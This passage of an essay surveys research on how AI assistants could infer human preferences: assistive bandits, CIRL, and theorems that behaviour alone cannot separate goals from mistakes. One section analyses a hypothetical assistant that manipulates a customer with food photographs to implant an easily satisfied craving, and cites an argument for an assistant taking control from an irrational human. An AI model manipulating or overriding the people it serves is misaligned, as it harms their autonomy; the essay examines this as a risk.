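| 2 | Coffee | Morning 1's tea was bad | Coffee | Good |
| 3 | Coffee | Morning 2's coffee was good | Coffee | Bad |
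| 4 | Tea | Morning 3's coffee was bad | Coffee | Good |
| 5 | Coffee | Morning 4's coffee was good | Coffee | Good |

On the fourth morning the person asks for tea. An obedient assistant would make it, but this one treats the request as evidence of how yesterday's coffee turned out. By its record so far, one of the two coffees was good and the only tea was not, so it makes coffee again. The person's next request will depend on the drink they actually had, so the assistant can learn from it how this coffee turned out, even though the person had asked for tea.

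The proof rests on the person's rule, which is a poor way to choose drinks but reveals whether each one was good. The assistant can work this out from the last drink and the new suggestion. It therefore always has the complete record of rewards that a lone player would have, and it can run the best known bandit strategy on that record.

Chan and colleagues generalise this with a lower limit on how much the person must communicate. For the assistant to pick a wrong option with probability at most f, the person's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits of information about which of the N options is best. With 16 options and a 10% error rate, that is 2.6 bits. The limit applies to every method of inference, so even an assistant with unlimited computing power can't help a person much if their suggestions are mostly noise.

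The result holds only if rewards are simply good or bad and the person never departs from the rule. The assistant also has to know the code, which is the same weakness Hadfield-Menell saw in typing out a reward function. An assistant that wrongly expected win-stay-lose-shift would take a sincere request for tea as a complaint about coffee.

### Experiments with the wrong model of the learner

Chan and colleagues measured that loss in simulation. Their simulated people chose among four options for 50 rounds. Each option had a fixed chance of a good outcome, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Choosing the best option in every round would give about 40 good outcomes on average. The researchers trained a separate neural network to assist each kind of person, then paired each trained assistant with every kind.

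There were five kinds of learner. An ε-greedy learner picks the option with the best record but chooses at random 10% of the time. A Thompson sampler picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given experience so far. The upper-credible-limit rule, which researchers have used to model human behaviour, adds a bonus for unfamiliar options and some noise. The Gittins index is the optimal strategy for an endless bandit with discounting. The fifth kind of learner used win-stay-lose-shift. Each figure is the number of good outcomes the assistant added or took away over the 50 rounds.

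| How the person learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes ε-greedy | Assistant assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

With the right model, the assistant improved the results of all four imperfect learners. Win-stay-lose-shift, a poor strategy on its own, reached a regret of 3.5 with the assistant's help, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The Gittins player had almost nothing to gain and did slightly worse with the assistant, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

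An assistant that assumed the person already knew what they wanted did worse than no help in every case but one. In a separate test, watching five choices made such an assistant's estimate of θ worse for three of the five kinds of learner.

A wrong model of learning is often, but not reliably, better than no model of learning. Assuming the person is ε-greedy helped all four imperfect learners, which makes it a reasonable default. Assuming the person plays the Gittins strategy reduced the rewards of everyone except the upper-credible-limit learner. An ε-greedy person gained only from an assistant trained for ε-greedy people. Nobody knows which of these rules, if any, describes a real person trying unfamiliar food. Chan and colleagues call the use of simple bandit strategies in place of human ones a major limitation.

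### Explore, observe, exploit

In a variant of the game, the assistant moves first and either picks an option itself or lets the person choose. It can learn about the person's taste only by giving up its turn. Training produced a three-stage plan that nobody had programmed. The assistant began by trying the options about equally often, so that the person got a fair impression of each. Next it let the person choose and observed their choices. In the last rounds it picked the option it had inferred was their favourite.

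With the newcomer, the assistant would alternate tea and coffee for a few mornings, let them choose for some mornings, and then bring their usual drink without having to ask. An assistant trained for a person who already knows what they want skipped the first stage, since there was nothing to teach. The first stage also answers part of the original objection, because the assistant can know that the newcomer needs more than one cup of each drink to find out which they prefer, even if it doesn't know which that is.

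### What an observer can learn without interfering

The assistant in these models controls what the person gets, but many systems can only watch. In 1998, Russell asked whether one could work out a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, examines this question for two models of the person.

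In the first, the only requirement is that the person has vanishing regret, meaning that their average loss per round goes to zero. In the second, the person is noisily rational, so their choices always stay partly random, but the estimated values behind those choices converge to the true ones. The results were the same for a single choice repeated many times and for tasks in which each action changes the situation.

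| What the observer wants to recover | Person with vanishing regret | Noisily rational person whose estimates converge |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible | Open |
| How likely a noisily rational person would be to choose each option | Impossible | Open |
| How much each option is worth | Impossible | Possible |

The observer can easily find the best option with the first person by predicting that it is whatever the person chose last time. It then has only the same losses as the person, each one round later, plus a loss of at most 1 for its first guess.

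Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can't work out how much a person values each drink if the person has tea every morning from the first day. Tea may be wonderful and the other drinks worthless, or all the drinks may be equally good. The person behaves identically and has zero regret in both cases, so any estimate the observer makes must be badly wrong in at least one.

This doesn't matter until the tea runs out. Then the observer doesn't know whether to offer coffee or juice, or whether the person would rather go without. The best action in one situation is often unavailable or unsuitable in another, and choosing a substitute requires knowing how the remaining options compare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that identifying only the best action "might not be very useful in practice", and would like reward functions that still lead to good behaviour in a different environment.

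The noisily rational person's choices reveal more about their preferences. Suppose they settle into having tea on 60% of mornings, coffee on 30% and juice on 10%. The observer can take logarithms of the ratios between these percentages and infer that tea is worth β × ln 2, or about 0.69β, more than coffee, and coffee β × ln 3, or about 1.10β, more than juice. If the tea runs out, the observer should offer coffee. The early mornings, when the person was still guessing, distort the percentages less and less as the record grows.

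The observer can do this only because the person keeps choosing drinks they like less. It also needs to know β to recover the actual values. The bound on its error grows as the person chooses the least popular option less often. This bound applies only once the person has chosen every option at least once, which could take a very long time with a large menu.

(The "open" entry for the best option looks odd next to the "possible" below it. In the repeated-choice case, an observer whose estimates are all within e of the truth loses at most 2e by picking the option that looks best. The open question concerns a particular rate of learning, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture but have not proved.)

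### Reading values from how someone explores

The impossibility result applies when the observer knows only that regret vanishes. If the observer also knows how the person explores, it can infer more about what the person wants. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies learners who follow known rules, such as dropping an option once the evidence against it is strong enough. The time a learner takes to drop an option then indicates how bad that option is. For example, someone will go back and forth for weeks between two similar teas but give up on a revolting one almost at once.

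They also proved that no observer's error in estimating an option's value can, in general, fall faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the learner tries that option. Halving this limit therefore takes four times as many tries. Efficient learners soon stop trying bad options, which makes the values of those options hard to estimate. The learner's rule for choosing must also respond to the rewards. A person who samples at random for a fixed period and then commits to the favourite reveals only which option won, even to an observer who knows their method.

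In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) instead try to infer what the learner currently believes about the options. Their method uses the probability of each choice and the learner's uncertainty to calculate the gap the learner sees between the options. It works only while the learner is still exploring. In a version of their model with two options and equal uncertainty of 1 about each, choosing tea 60% of the time corresponds to a believed gap of about 0.51. Misreading the 60% as 60.9% puts the estimated gap off by about 0.05, while misreading 99% as 99.9%, an error of the same size, puts it off by about 1.5.

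The experiments also show that this can take a lot of data. When the observer had to estimate the probabilities from behaviour, Petriconi and colleagues had the simulated learner make 500 to 2,000 choices at a time without updating its beliefs. At one drink a day, even the smallest batch would take more than 16 months. A person's beliefs can also be false. Someone who has had one burnt coffee may be confident that they dislike coffee, and an assistant that recovers this belief perfectly has mainly learned that the person should try another cup.

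An assistant that can act has a large advantage over all these observers. For example, it can offer coffee while there is still tea in the cupboard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open how much their predictor would gain from acting through the person, as in Chan and colleagues' model, but the tea drinker example suggests it could gain a lot.

### Recognising a good outcome

The assistive bandit assumes that the person can recognise what they like when they get it, which is a weaker assumption than that they know it in advance. The assistant learns only from the person's reactions to rewards they have felt. The assumption is safe for drinks, and it also fits much ordinary uncertainty about what one wants, such as which films to watch or how to arrange a desk.

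People can value each outcome correctly and still combine those values badly when they choose. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a person who overweights losses and exaggerates small probabilities. Their assistant sees what kind of outcome occurred, though not its value to the person, and it knows the exact form of the bias. It looks for the values that would explain the person's past choices and then removes the distortion. Even with such precise knowledge of the bias, the results were weak. Where the riskier option was better, the person alone earned 82.0 on average, the person and assistant together earned 84.1, and an unbiased learner earned 100.4. The gain from assistance was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). Where the safer option was better, the person's caution happened to be useful,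 and the assistant reduced their average from 161.4 to 159.2.

The assistant also has to ask at the right time. If the takeaway customer orders the next evening's meal straight after eating, before the regret sets in, the order reflects only the enjoyment, and even an assistant that has learned to interpret orders perfectly will conclude that the chicken was a good choice. Hadfield-Menell described a similar problem at Facebook, which could measure how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it.

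The bandit model also assumes that people can try things repeatedly and that one round doesn't affect the next, which Chan and colleagues list as a limitation. Few people can try several careers for a few weeks each, and someone who samples an addictive drug may enjoy the alternatives less afterwards. Finally, the model assumes that how much a person likes each option is fixed and that they discover it by trying the option, so it would not cover a preference that forms in conversation with the assistant.

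## The case that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

The assistants that did well in the last two sections had a correct description of how the person makes mistakes. In its strongest form, the objection to CIRL is that the assistant cannot get this description by watching the person for longer.

### A complete record of behaviour

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He sets practical obstacles aside by supposing that the assistant has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. For the takeaway customer, the table contains tonight's order, the order they would have placed after a bad night's sleep, and what they would say about either order at breakfast. The assistant only has to find some reasonable approximation to what the customer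 wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is still wide open.

A machine-learning model normally improves as its predictions become more accurate. But the table already predicts the customer perfectly, and an assistant that follows it orders fried chicken whenever the customer would. In Christiano's words, accuracy leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the customer, the assistant must sometimes depart from the table, and it needs a reason to overrule the nine o'clock order and not the breakfast remark. Only a model of the person's mistakes can provide that reason, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

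The assistant that tallied the customer's orders learned from nothing else, but its 95% accuracy after 15 orders depended on its designer's assumption that the rarer order was the mistake. An assistant that accurately predicted the customer's behaviour and copied it would order the light meal on 70% of evenings and be right 70% of the time. The assumption added the other 25 points. The chess models also outplayed the people they learned from by favouring the most common move. The rules of chess settle who wins, so everyone could see the improvement, but no such rules settle which meal the customer wanted.

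Christiano doubts that anyone could simply write down the missing model of human error. The usual models add random noise to rational choice, whereas human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If someone did find a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it would most likely be reproductive success, which isn't what the person wants help with. A simple error model is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, which people do almost rationally, but he doesn't expect it to be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

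### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the problem into theorems. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function. The planner, p, is a rule that takes any reward function and returns the behaviour of someone who had it, so it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. What the person actually does in every situation, their policy π, is the result of applying one to the other:

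p(R) = π

The assistant knows π completely, as with Christiano's table, and wants to know R. Any pair that produces π fits all the evidence the assistant could ever collect.

Suppose the takeaway customer always orders the light meal when rested and the heavy meal when tired. Here are five pairs that produce this behaviour.

| Explanation | Value of light and heavy when rested | Value of light and heavy when tired | How the customer chooses | What the assistant should bring |
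|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | The better dish when rested, the heavy dish when tired | The light meal every night |
| Perfect planner | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Always the better dish | Whatever the customer would order |
| No goals | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | By a fixed habit that ignores value | Anything |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | Always the worse dish | Whatever the customer would not order |
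| Temptation reversed | −1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | The worse dish when rested, the heavy dish when tired | The heavy meal every night |

All five predict the same order in every situation, so no observation can favour one over another, yet they imply incompatible instructions for the assistant. The perfect planner looks sensible here, because a tired person might well want a different dinner, but it looks less sensible over a whole life, where it implies that the customer wants every typo they make, every wrong turning they take and every game of chess they lose.

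The first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call trivial, uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. A customer with this planner could value heartburn above everything else and would still order the same dinners. For the Bayesian formula behind IRL, this means that the probability of the behaviour given a reward function has no value until someone says how likely each planner is:

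P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

Behaviour doesn't supply P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

An assistant that doesn't know the planner can do very badly. Whatever it does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half of the maximum possible loss. If each dish is worth something between −1 and 1, the most it can lose in an evening is 2, by bringing a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An assistant that always brings the light meal risks losing the full 2, while one that tosses a coin loses at most 1 on average, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted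 the paper, saw little new in this part and recommended more emphasis on the result about simplicity.

This ambiguity is worse than the one in the previous section's tea example. The observer there couldn't tell how much the person valued coffee, but could have found out by taking the tea away. Here π already specifies behaviour on evenings without tea and in every other situation anyone could arrange, so no further test would resolve the ambiguity.

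### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists always have more theories than their data can decide between, and they usually prefer the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, Occam's razor, does not let the assistant separate a person's goals from their mistakes using behaviour alone. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps.

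1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, whatever it is. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns it into π. So π is at most slightly more complex than this pair.
2. Other short instructions turn π into the unhelpful explanations in the table. The perfect planner needs a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, plus a loop that picks the action with the highest reward. The customer with no goals needs only π and a zero. The perfect minimiser is the perfect planner with two minus signs.
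3. Each of these explanations is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one there is.

If the simplest pair took a million bits to write down and the conversions took 200, each of the three would need at most 1,000,200 bits.

Adding the two minus signs to the correct explanation, (p, R), gives (−p, −R), which also fits the behaviour. Here −p treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. Temptation and temptation reversed are such a pair. Their descriptions are about equally long, so choosing the simpler explanation cannot separate the customer's reward function from its exact opposite.

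Even an explanation that is almost the simplest can be very improbable, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. One that is 200 bits longer than the simplest would have almost no chance. To show that the prior favours the unhelpful explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the sensible one is much longer. They only conjecture this. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify how far the person falls short in each situation. In one experiment on anchoring bias, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation must include such details, but one that treats the person as a perfect planner, who never errs, or a perfect minimiser, who always does, can leave them out.

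How people interpret behaviour also depends on who is judging it. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same conduct in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So a judgment that something was a mistake seems to contain information that the behaviour doesn't.

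Critics have found a gap in this reasoning. If the customer really does prefer light meals and weaken when tired, the shortest program that produces their orders may work by calculating those two things. The unhelpful explanations all have to contain π, so they would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Pointing out that the sensible explanation is complicated does not answer this objection, since human behaviour is complicated too. A NIPS reviewer made a related complaint about the draft, saying that it had not justified its strong assumption that facts about bias are complex. The authors' reply convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score.

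The conjecture remains unproved, but that helps CIRL less than it might appear to. On Christiano's picture of the brain, the shortest program is unlikely to consist of a tidy planner and a tidy reward function. Even if it did, a program that reversed which meal was the temptation would be about as short, and the choice of programming language might determine which of the two was a few bits shorter, so the assistant would still not know whether to bring the light meal or the heavy one every night.

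Adjusting the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if long running times also count against an explanation. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would rule out all three unhelpful explanations in their pure form. But it would still allow an explanation in which the customer has no goals on weekdays and plans perfectly at weekends, as well as many others that divide up the week differently.

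### Looking inside the person

An assistant with access to the person's brain would have evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and is judging by the cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites, but either would explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

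Looking inside an agent's program can separate its goals from its mistakes only if the program's labels mean what they appear to mean, and neurons have no labels. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier informal version of the theorem, describes a case in which even complete knowledge of the mechanism doesn't settle what the agent's goal is. A simple agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch might stand for coercive brain surgery, release from tiresome social obligations, or a change in what the agent enjoys. Each reading gives the agent a different goal, and all of them are compatible with its full algorithm.

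### Whether CIRL inherits the problem

In CIRL the person knows the assistant is watching and can try to teach it, but teaching is also behaviour. If the customer types "please stop me ordering chicken", the message becomes one more entry in the table, and adding a reward for typing it makes the perfect-planner explanation fit again.

In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong objects that CIRL makes two untrue assumptions, that the person knows θ and that they are either rational or noisily rational in one specific way. He then considers an assistant that can manipulate the person. Suppose it could send the takeaway customer photographs of fried chicken every evening until they order it nightly and say they love it. The customer may still prefer the light meal but have lost the ability to act on that preference. Or they may always have preferred chicken if someone sends photographs and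 a light meal otherwise. Both explanations fit everything the customer does. An assistant that accepts the second will send the photographs if chicken dinners are easier to provide. Armstrong adds that designers can't simply program the assistant to recognise manipulation, because anyone able to do that would already have solved the problem.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small probability of the second explanation can be enough to sway the assistant if the implanted goal is easy to satisfy. Suppose leaving the customer alone is worth 10 on either explanation, while sending the photographs is worth 1,000 if the craving is a real goal and 4 if it isn't. An assistant that gives the craving a 1% chance of being a real goal expects 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 4 = 13.96 from sending them, which is more than the 10 from leaving the customer alone. They present this as the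 darker side of Milli and colleagues' case for disobedience, in which an assistant that served people best "would take control away from an irrational human".

Other researchers replied that an early version of the criticism was aimed at an assistant nobody had proposed. In CIRL, θ is fixed before the game starts, so nothing the assistant does can change it. An assistant with one consistent model also can't expect to push its own beliefs in a convenient direction. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that the customer prefers the heavy meal, and expects 80% of their answers to be true. It will hear "heavy" with probability 44%, which would raise its estimate to 73%, and "light" with probability 56%, which would lower it to 14%. On average its estimate stays at 40%. If the assistant knows that photographs make anybody say "heavy", it will learn nothing from that answer, and if it doesn't know, it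 has no reason to send the photographs. This kind of manipulation appears only if the designer uses one model to predict the customer's answer and an inconsistent one to interpret it.

This seems a sound defence against the charge that a CIRL assistant would corrupt its own evidence. It doesn't deal with the customer who has always wanted chicken if someone sends photographs, because a consistent assistant can treat that conditional wish as a fixed θ. How seriously the assistant takes that interpretation depends on the prior and on the model that connects θ to behaviour, and somebody has to provide both. At least one researcher who made this defence doubted that anyone could build such a model. The two sides disagree about how a CIRL assistant would treat the customer, but neither claims that the assistant could learn from behaviour alone what counts as a mistake.

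A commenter on *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considered these failings minor. The commenter asked how anyone could expect an AI to figure out what a person wants if the person can't, and whether any other scheme handles such people better. Armstrong regards the problem as fundamental. But the theorem applies to every method that infers goals from behaviour, so it gives no reason to prefer another such method to CIRL.

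### Supplying the missing assumption

People routinely distinguish goals from mistakes, and they largely agree on which is which. Hardly anyone argues, for example, that people value paying prices close to a number they have just heard. *Humans interpreting humans* gives the example of a drunk person, whom everyone expects to be worse at carrying out long-term plans. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. *Normative assumptions: regret* defines one as an assumption that distinguishes between two pairs that produce the same behaviour. A designer can build such an assumption into the prior or add it as an extra rule for updating on evidence.

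A single normative assumption can rule out four of the five explanations in the table. Assume that the takeaway customer regrets a dinner exactly when the other dish would have been better for them. Suppose they regret the heavy meals they order when tired and never regret the light meals they order when rested. The regret on tired evenings rules out the perfect planner, temptation reversed and the customer with no goals, because none of these makes the light meal better on those evenings. The absence of regret on rested evenings rules out the perfect minimiser, which leaves only temptation.

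An assumption of this kind also makes simplicity useful again. *Normative assumptions: regret* gives the example of someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. If their statements are true, they prefer the sword. But they could still be someone who does the opposite of whatever serves their goals, and who tried to lie about the sword and failed. If they can influence which gift they get and repeatedly choose the sword, this second explanation must add that they are good at obtaining gifts but bad at lying about them. Occam's razor counts against that added complexity, which it could not do without the assumption about regret.

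Regret isn't always accurate. People may hide their disappointment with a present from a formal relative, and some people regret every choice they make. An assistant that relied on regret alone might also try to minimise it, perhaps by hiding the other dish from the customer. The designer has to judge from context when to trust regret, and the more exceptions they allow, the less the assumption rules out.

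### What shouldn't matter

Testing choices for logical consistency requires a judgement about which circumstances matter, so it may be no more neutral a standard than regret. Consistency requires that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But we don't call someone irrational for choosing cereal over curry at breakfast and curry over cereal at lunch. Those choices conflict only if the time of day shouldn't matter. *Normative assumptions* concludes that rationality is mostly a theory about which differences between situations are irrelevant.

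The post tests this idea on three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. In the second, they offer more because the seller has complimented rather than insulted them. In the third, the seller's remarks and the buyer's decision will be broadcast to the world. The shift in price could be the same in all three, but the post classifies the first as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. A commenter adds that even a money pump, a series of trades that returns someone to where they began but with less money, proves nothing by itself, because the person might enjoy making the trades.

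The disagreement about the takeaway customer is of this kind. If being tired is like the time of day, the customer wants chicken on tired evenings and the assistant should bring it. If it's more like a random number, the customer has a weakness and the assistant should help them resist it. Their orders are consistent with both readings, and it isn't obvious which one most people would choose.

A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposes assuming only that people learn from repetition. A toddler who puts a cricket in their mouth the first time, but by the fiftieth reliably picks the cupcake and smiles, presumably prefers the cupcake. That inference seems right for the toddler. But the takeaway customer may order chicken more often over the years, and the same assumption would then imply that they prefer the chicken, a conclusion they would reject at breakfast.

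### Asking people, and reading what they write

An obvious source of normative assumptions is what people say about their own values. *Normative assumptions* argues that the designer must then work out which statements to believe, because people mislead others and themselves. A designer could train the assistant on a database of labelled lies, but the labels are also things that people said. Yet people often see through false claims. In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong describes watching someone claim values they clearly lack, and noticing the grimaces and hesitation. He finds this puzzling, because it seems that no amount of behaviour could show what the person's values are. The observer must already have some assumptions about what a grimace means.

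How many assumptions an assistant would need is an open question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) sketches an optimistic and a pessimistic answer. In the optimistic one, a designer labels a few cases, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", and the assistant forms a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then treat psychology papers and novels as evidence about what people want, rather than only as records of what people wrote. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases use much of the same machinery in the brain, as when moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. The labels then don't generalise far, and the assistant may classify a preference as a bias, or the reverse, in unfamiliar cases. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories would be badly defined.

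Language models are some evidence for the optimistic answer. In everyday cases, they can usually identify what a person wanted and where that person made a mistake. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they learned to do it from an enormous amount of human writing in which people had already made such judgements. But it suggests that normative assumptions are easier to obtain than one might have guessed from the mathematics.

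Another proposal, from a commenter on Armstrong's post, compares what people do with what they approve of. The two have different biases, so if the customer orders chicken at nine but approves of salad when asked at breakfast, at least one of the two is mistaken. People usually discount the future less when they state a preference than when they act on one, and the commenter takes approval to be generally less biased. The comparison would reduce the labelling a designer has to do but, as the commenter accepts, wouldn't remove the need for it, because a designer can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the order or the approval is mistaken. Perhaps the customer says salad because they would be embarrassed to say anything else.

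Armstrong has complained that people misread the theorem, either dismissing it as irrelevant or taking it to mean that nobody can know anything about what others want. The second reading fails because the theorem concerns an observer with no normative assumptions at all, and no human observer is like that. A friend who says "you always regret it" relies on the same kind of assumption that the assistant would need, and may well be right about the chicken. Nothing in the mathematics limits how good such an assumption can be, or prevents an assistant from using it more consistently than the friend does. (Experiments that start from a modest assumption and learn people's biases from data come up in a later section.)

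The theorem does mean that somebody has to supply the assumption. If the designer thinks tiredness shouldn't count and the customer thinks it should, an assistant that follows the designer will keep bringing salad, and it can't learn that this is a mistake by observing more of the customer's orders.

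## The case that some preferences do not exist until a choice is posed

The arguments so far assume that the takeaway customer has a goal, even if their orders can't show what it is. Some psychologists and economists doubt this. They think people often have no ranking of the options until somebody asks, then work one out on the spot, and that the wording of the question affects the result. If so, there may be no goal behind a person's answers for an assistant to find.

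### Preference reversals

The classic evidence is *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), in which 173 students saw pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it.

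Of the 173 students, 127 contradicted themselves every time they chose the safer bet, by later putting a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite contradiction was rare. The students had also rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average was 2.94, and it was as high for the choices they later contradicted as for the others, so they weren't simply indifferent.

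The safer bet won 51% of the choices but got the higher price only 12% of the time. If each student had one ranking and sometimes departed from it by chance, the bet that most of them preferred would tend to come out ahead in both choices and prices. Real money and careful thought reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for cash, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. After choosing the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time.

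One student in this research chose the safer bet three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes. A trader who relied on his answers could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points.

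Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to the different methods people use for the two tasks. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, so the $16 strongly influences the price. Choosing between two bets has no such starting point. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this account. Differences in the amount to lose affected only the choices, and differences in the amount to win affected only the prices.

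Slovic later described such preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them while answering instead of recalling them. This differs from systematic error, in which a person departs from a preference they already have, as when a customer gives in to temptation. The students had two ways of producing an answer and no earlier answer to compare them with. Their selling prices for the riskier bets averaged $3.56 above the bets' average payoff. That could mean the prices were the mistake, but people who like long shots may reasonably value them above their average payoff. The price also depends on whether people are asked about buying or selling. When other students gave the highest price they would pay for similar bets, the average was about 4 cents below the payoff.

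An assistant that learned only from the students' choices would often infer a different reward function than one that learned only from their prices. Collecting both kinds of data would reveal the conflict but wouldn't resolve it. People clearly prefer a certain $4 to a certain $1, but reversals appear when each option is better in one respect, as with a likely small win and an unlikely large one, or dinner tonight and health next year.

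### The inner rational agent

Economists have the same difficulty when they judge which policies benefit people whose choices are inconsistent. A common approach is to work out what somebody would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and treat that as their real preference. Economists and philosophers call this preference purification. An assistant that subtracts a model of human error from someone's behaviour does much the same thing.

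Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, removing the shell's distortions should reveal the inner agent's consistent preferences. They see no reason to believe that such preferences exist in general.

Infante and colleagues accept that economists can safely call some choices mistakes, such as when several suppliers sell identical electricity and a household picks an expensive tariff because the price lists are confusing. Everybody would rather pay less for the same thing, so prices rank the tariffs independently of the household's judgement. No such independent ranking exists for coffee mugs. In an experiment they describe, students who had just received a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students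 who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups had the same options for what to take home. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first price was too high or the second too low.

Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would improve his health. But he has no formula for weighing pleasure against health, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula must exist. If reasoning leaves the question open, he breaks no rule of logic by following his inclination and taking the more prominent item, as Joe does.

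Joe has no fixed preference between cake and fruit, so a cafeteria manager who wanted to serve him could not discover one by studying him. One could insist that a rational person must have such a preference, but SuperReasoner would then have to make one up, arbitrarily if necessary, and it would belong to an imaginary person rather than to Joe.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, defends a version of purification and denies that it needs an inner agent. In his view, if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, those ordinary facts show that health matters more to him than sweets. This resembles the earlier normative assumption about the takeaway customer's regret.

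Infante and colleagues, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), answer that what Joe regrets depends on when he is asked. In front of the mirror, he thinks about his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, if he hadn't brought enough money for cake, he would regret having to eat the fruit. He also thinks that life's small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. Asking Joe which situation better represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on which one he is in at the time.

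*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence. It argues that purified preferences can simply be the ones a person would have if their attitudes were consistent with each other, so no hidden process needs to produce them. This avoids the implausible psychology, but Joe could become consistent by always preferring cake or by always preferring fruit. Choosing between these two options still requires knowing which of his attitudes matter most, and Joe weighs them differently in different places.

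The critique is strongest where the person's considered judgements conflict. It is weaker for somebody who regrets the same choice whenever they are asked. The takeaway customer could be either. An assistant could find out by asking them at various times of day rather than only at breakfast.

### Incomplete preferences

Joe's case suggests that a person can fail to rank two options without thinking them equally good. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose somebody can't choose between a job near their family and a more interesting job abroad. If they thought the two jobs equally good, adding $100 to the salary of the job abroad should make them prefer it. Most people in this position would still be undecided, so they didn't think the jobs equally good, and their preferences are incomplete.

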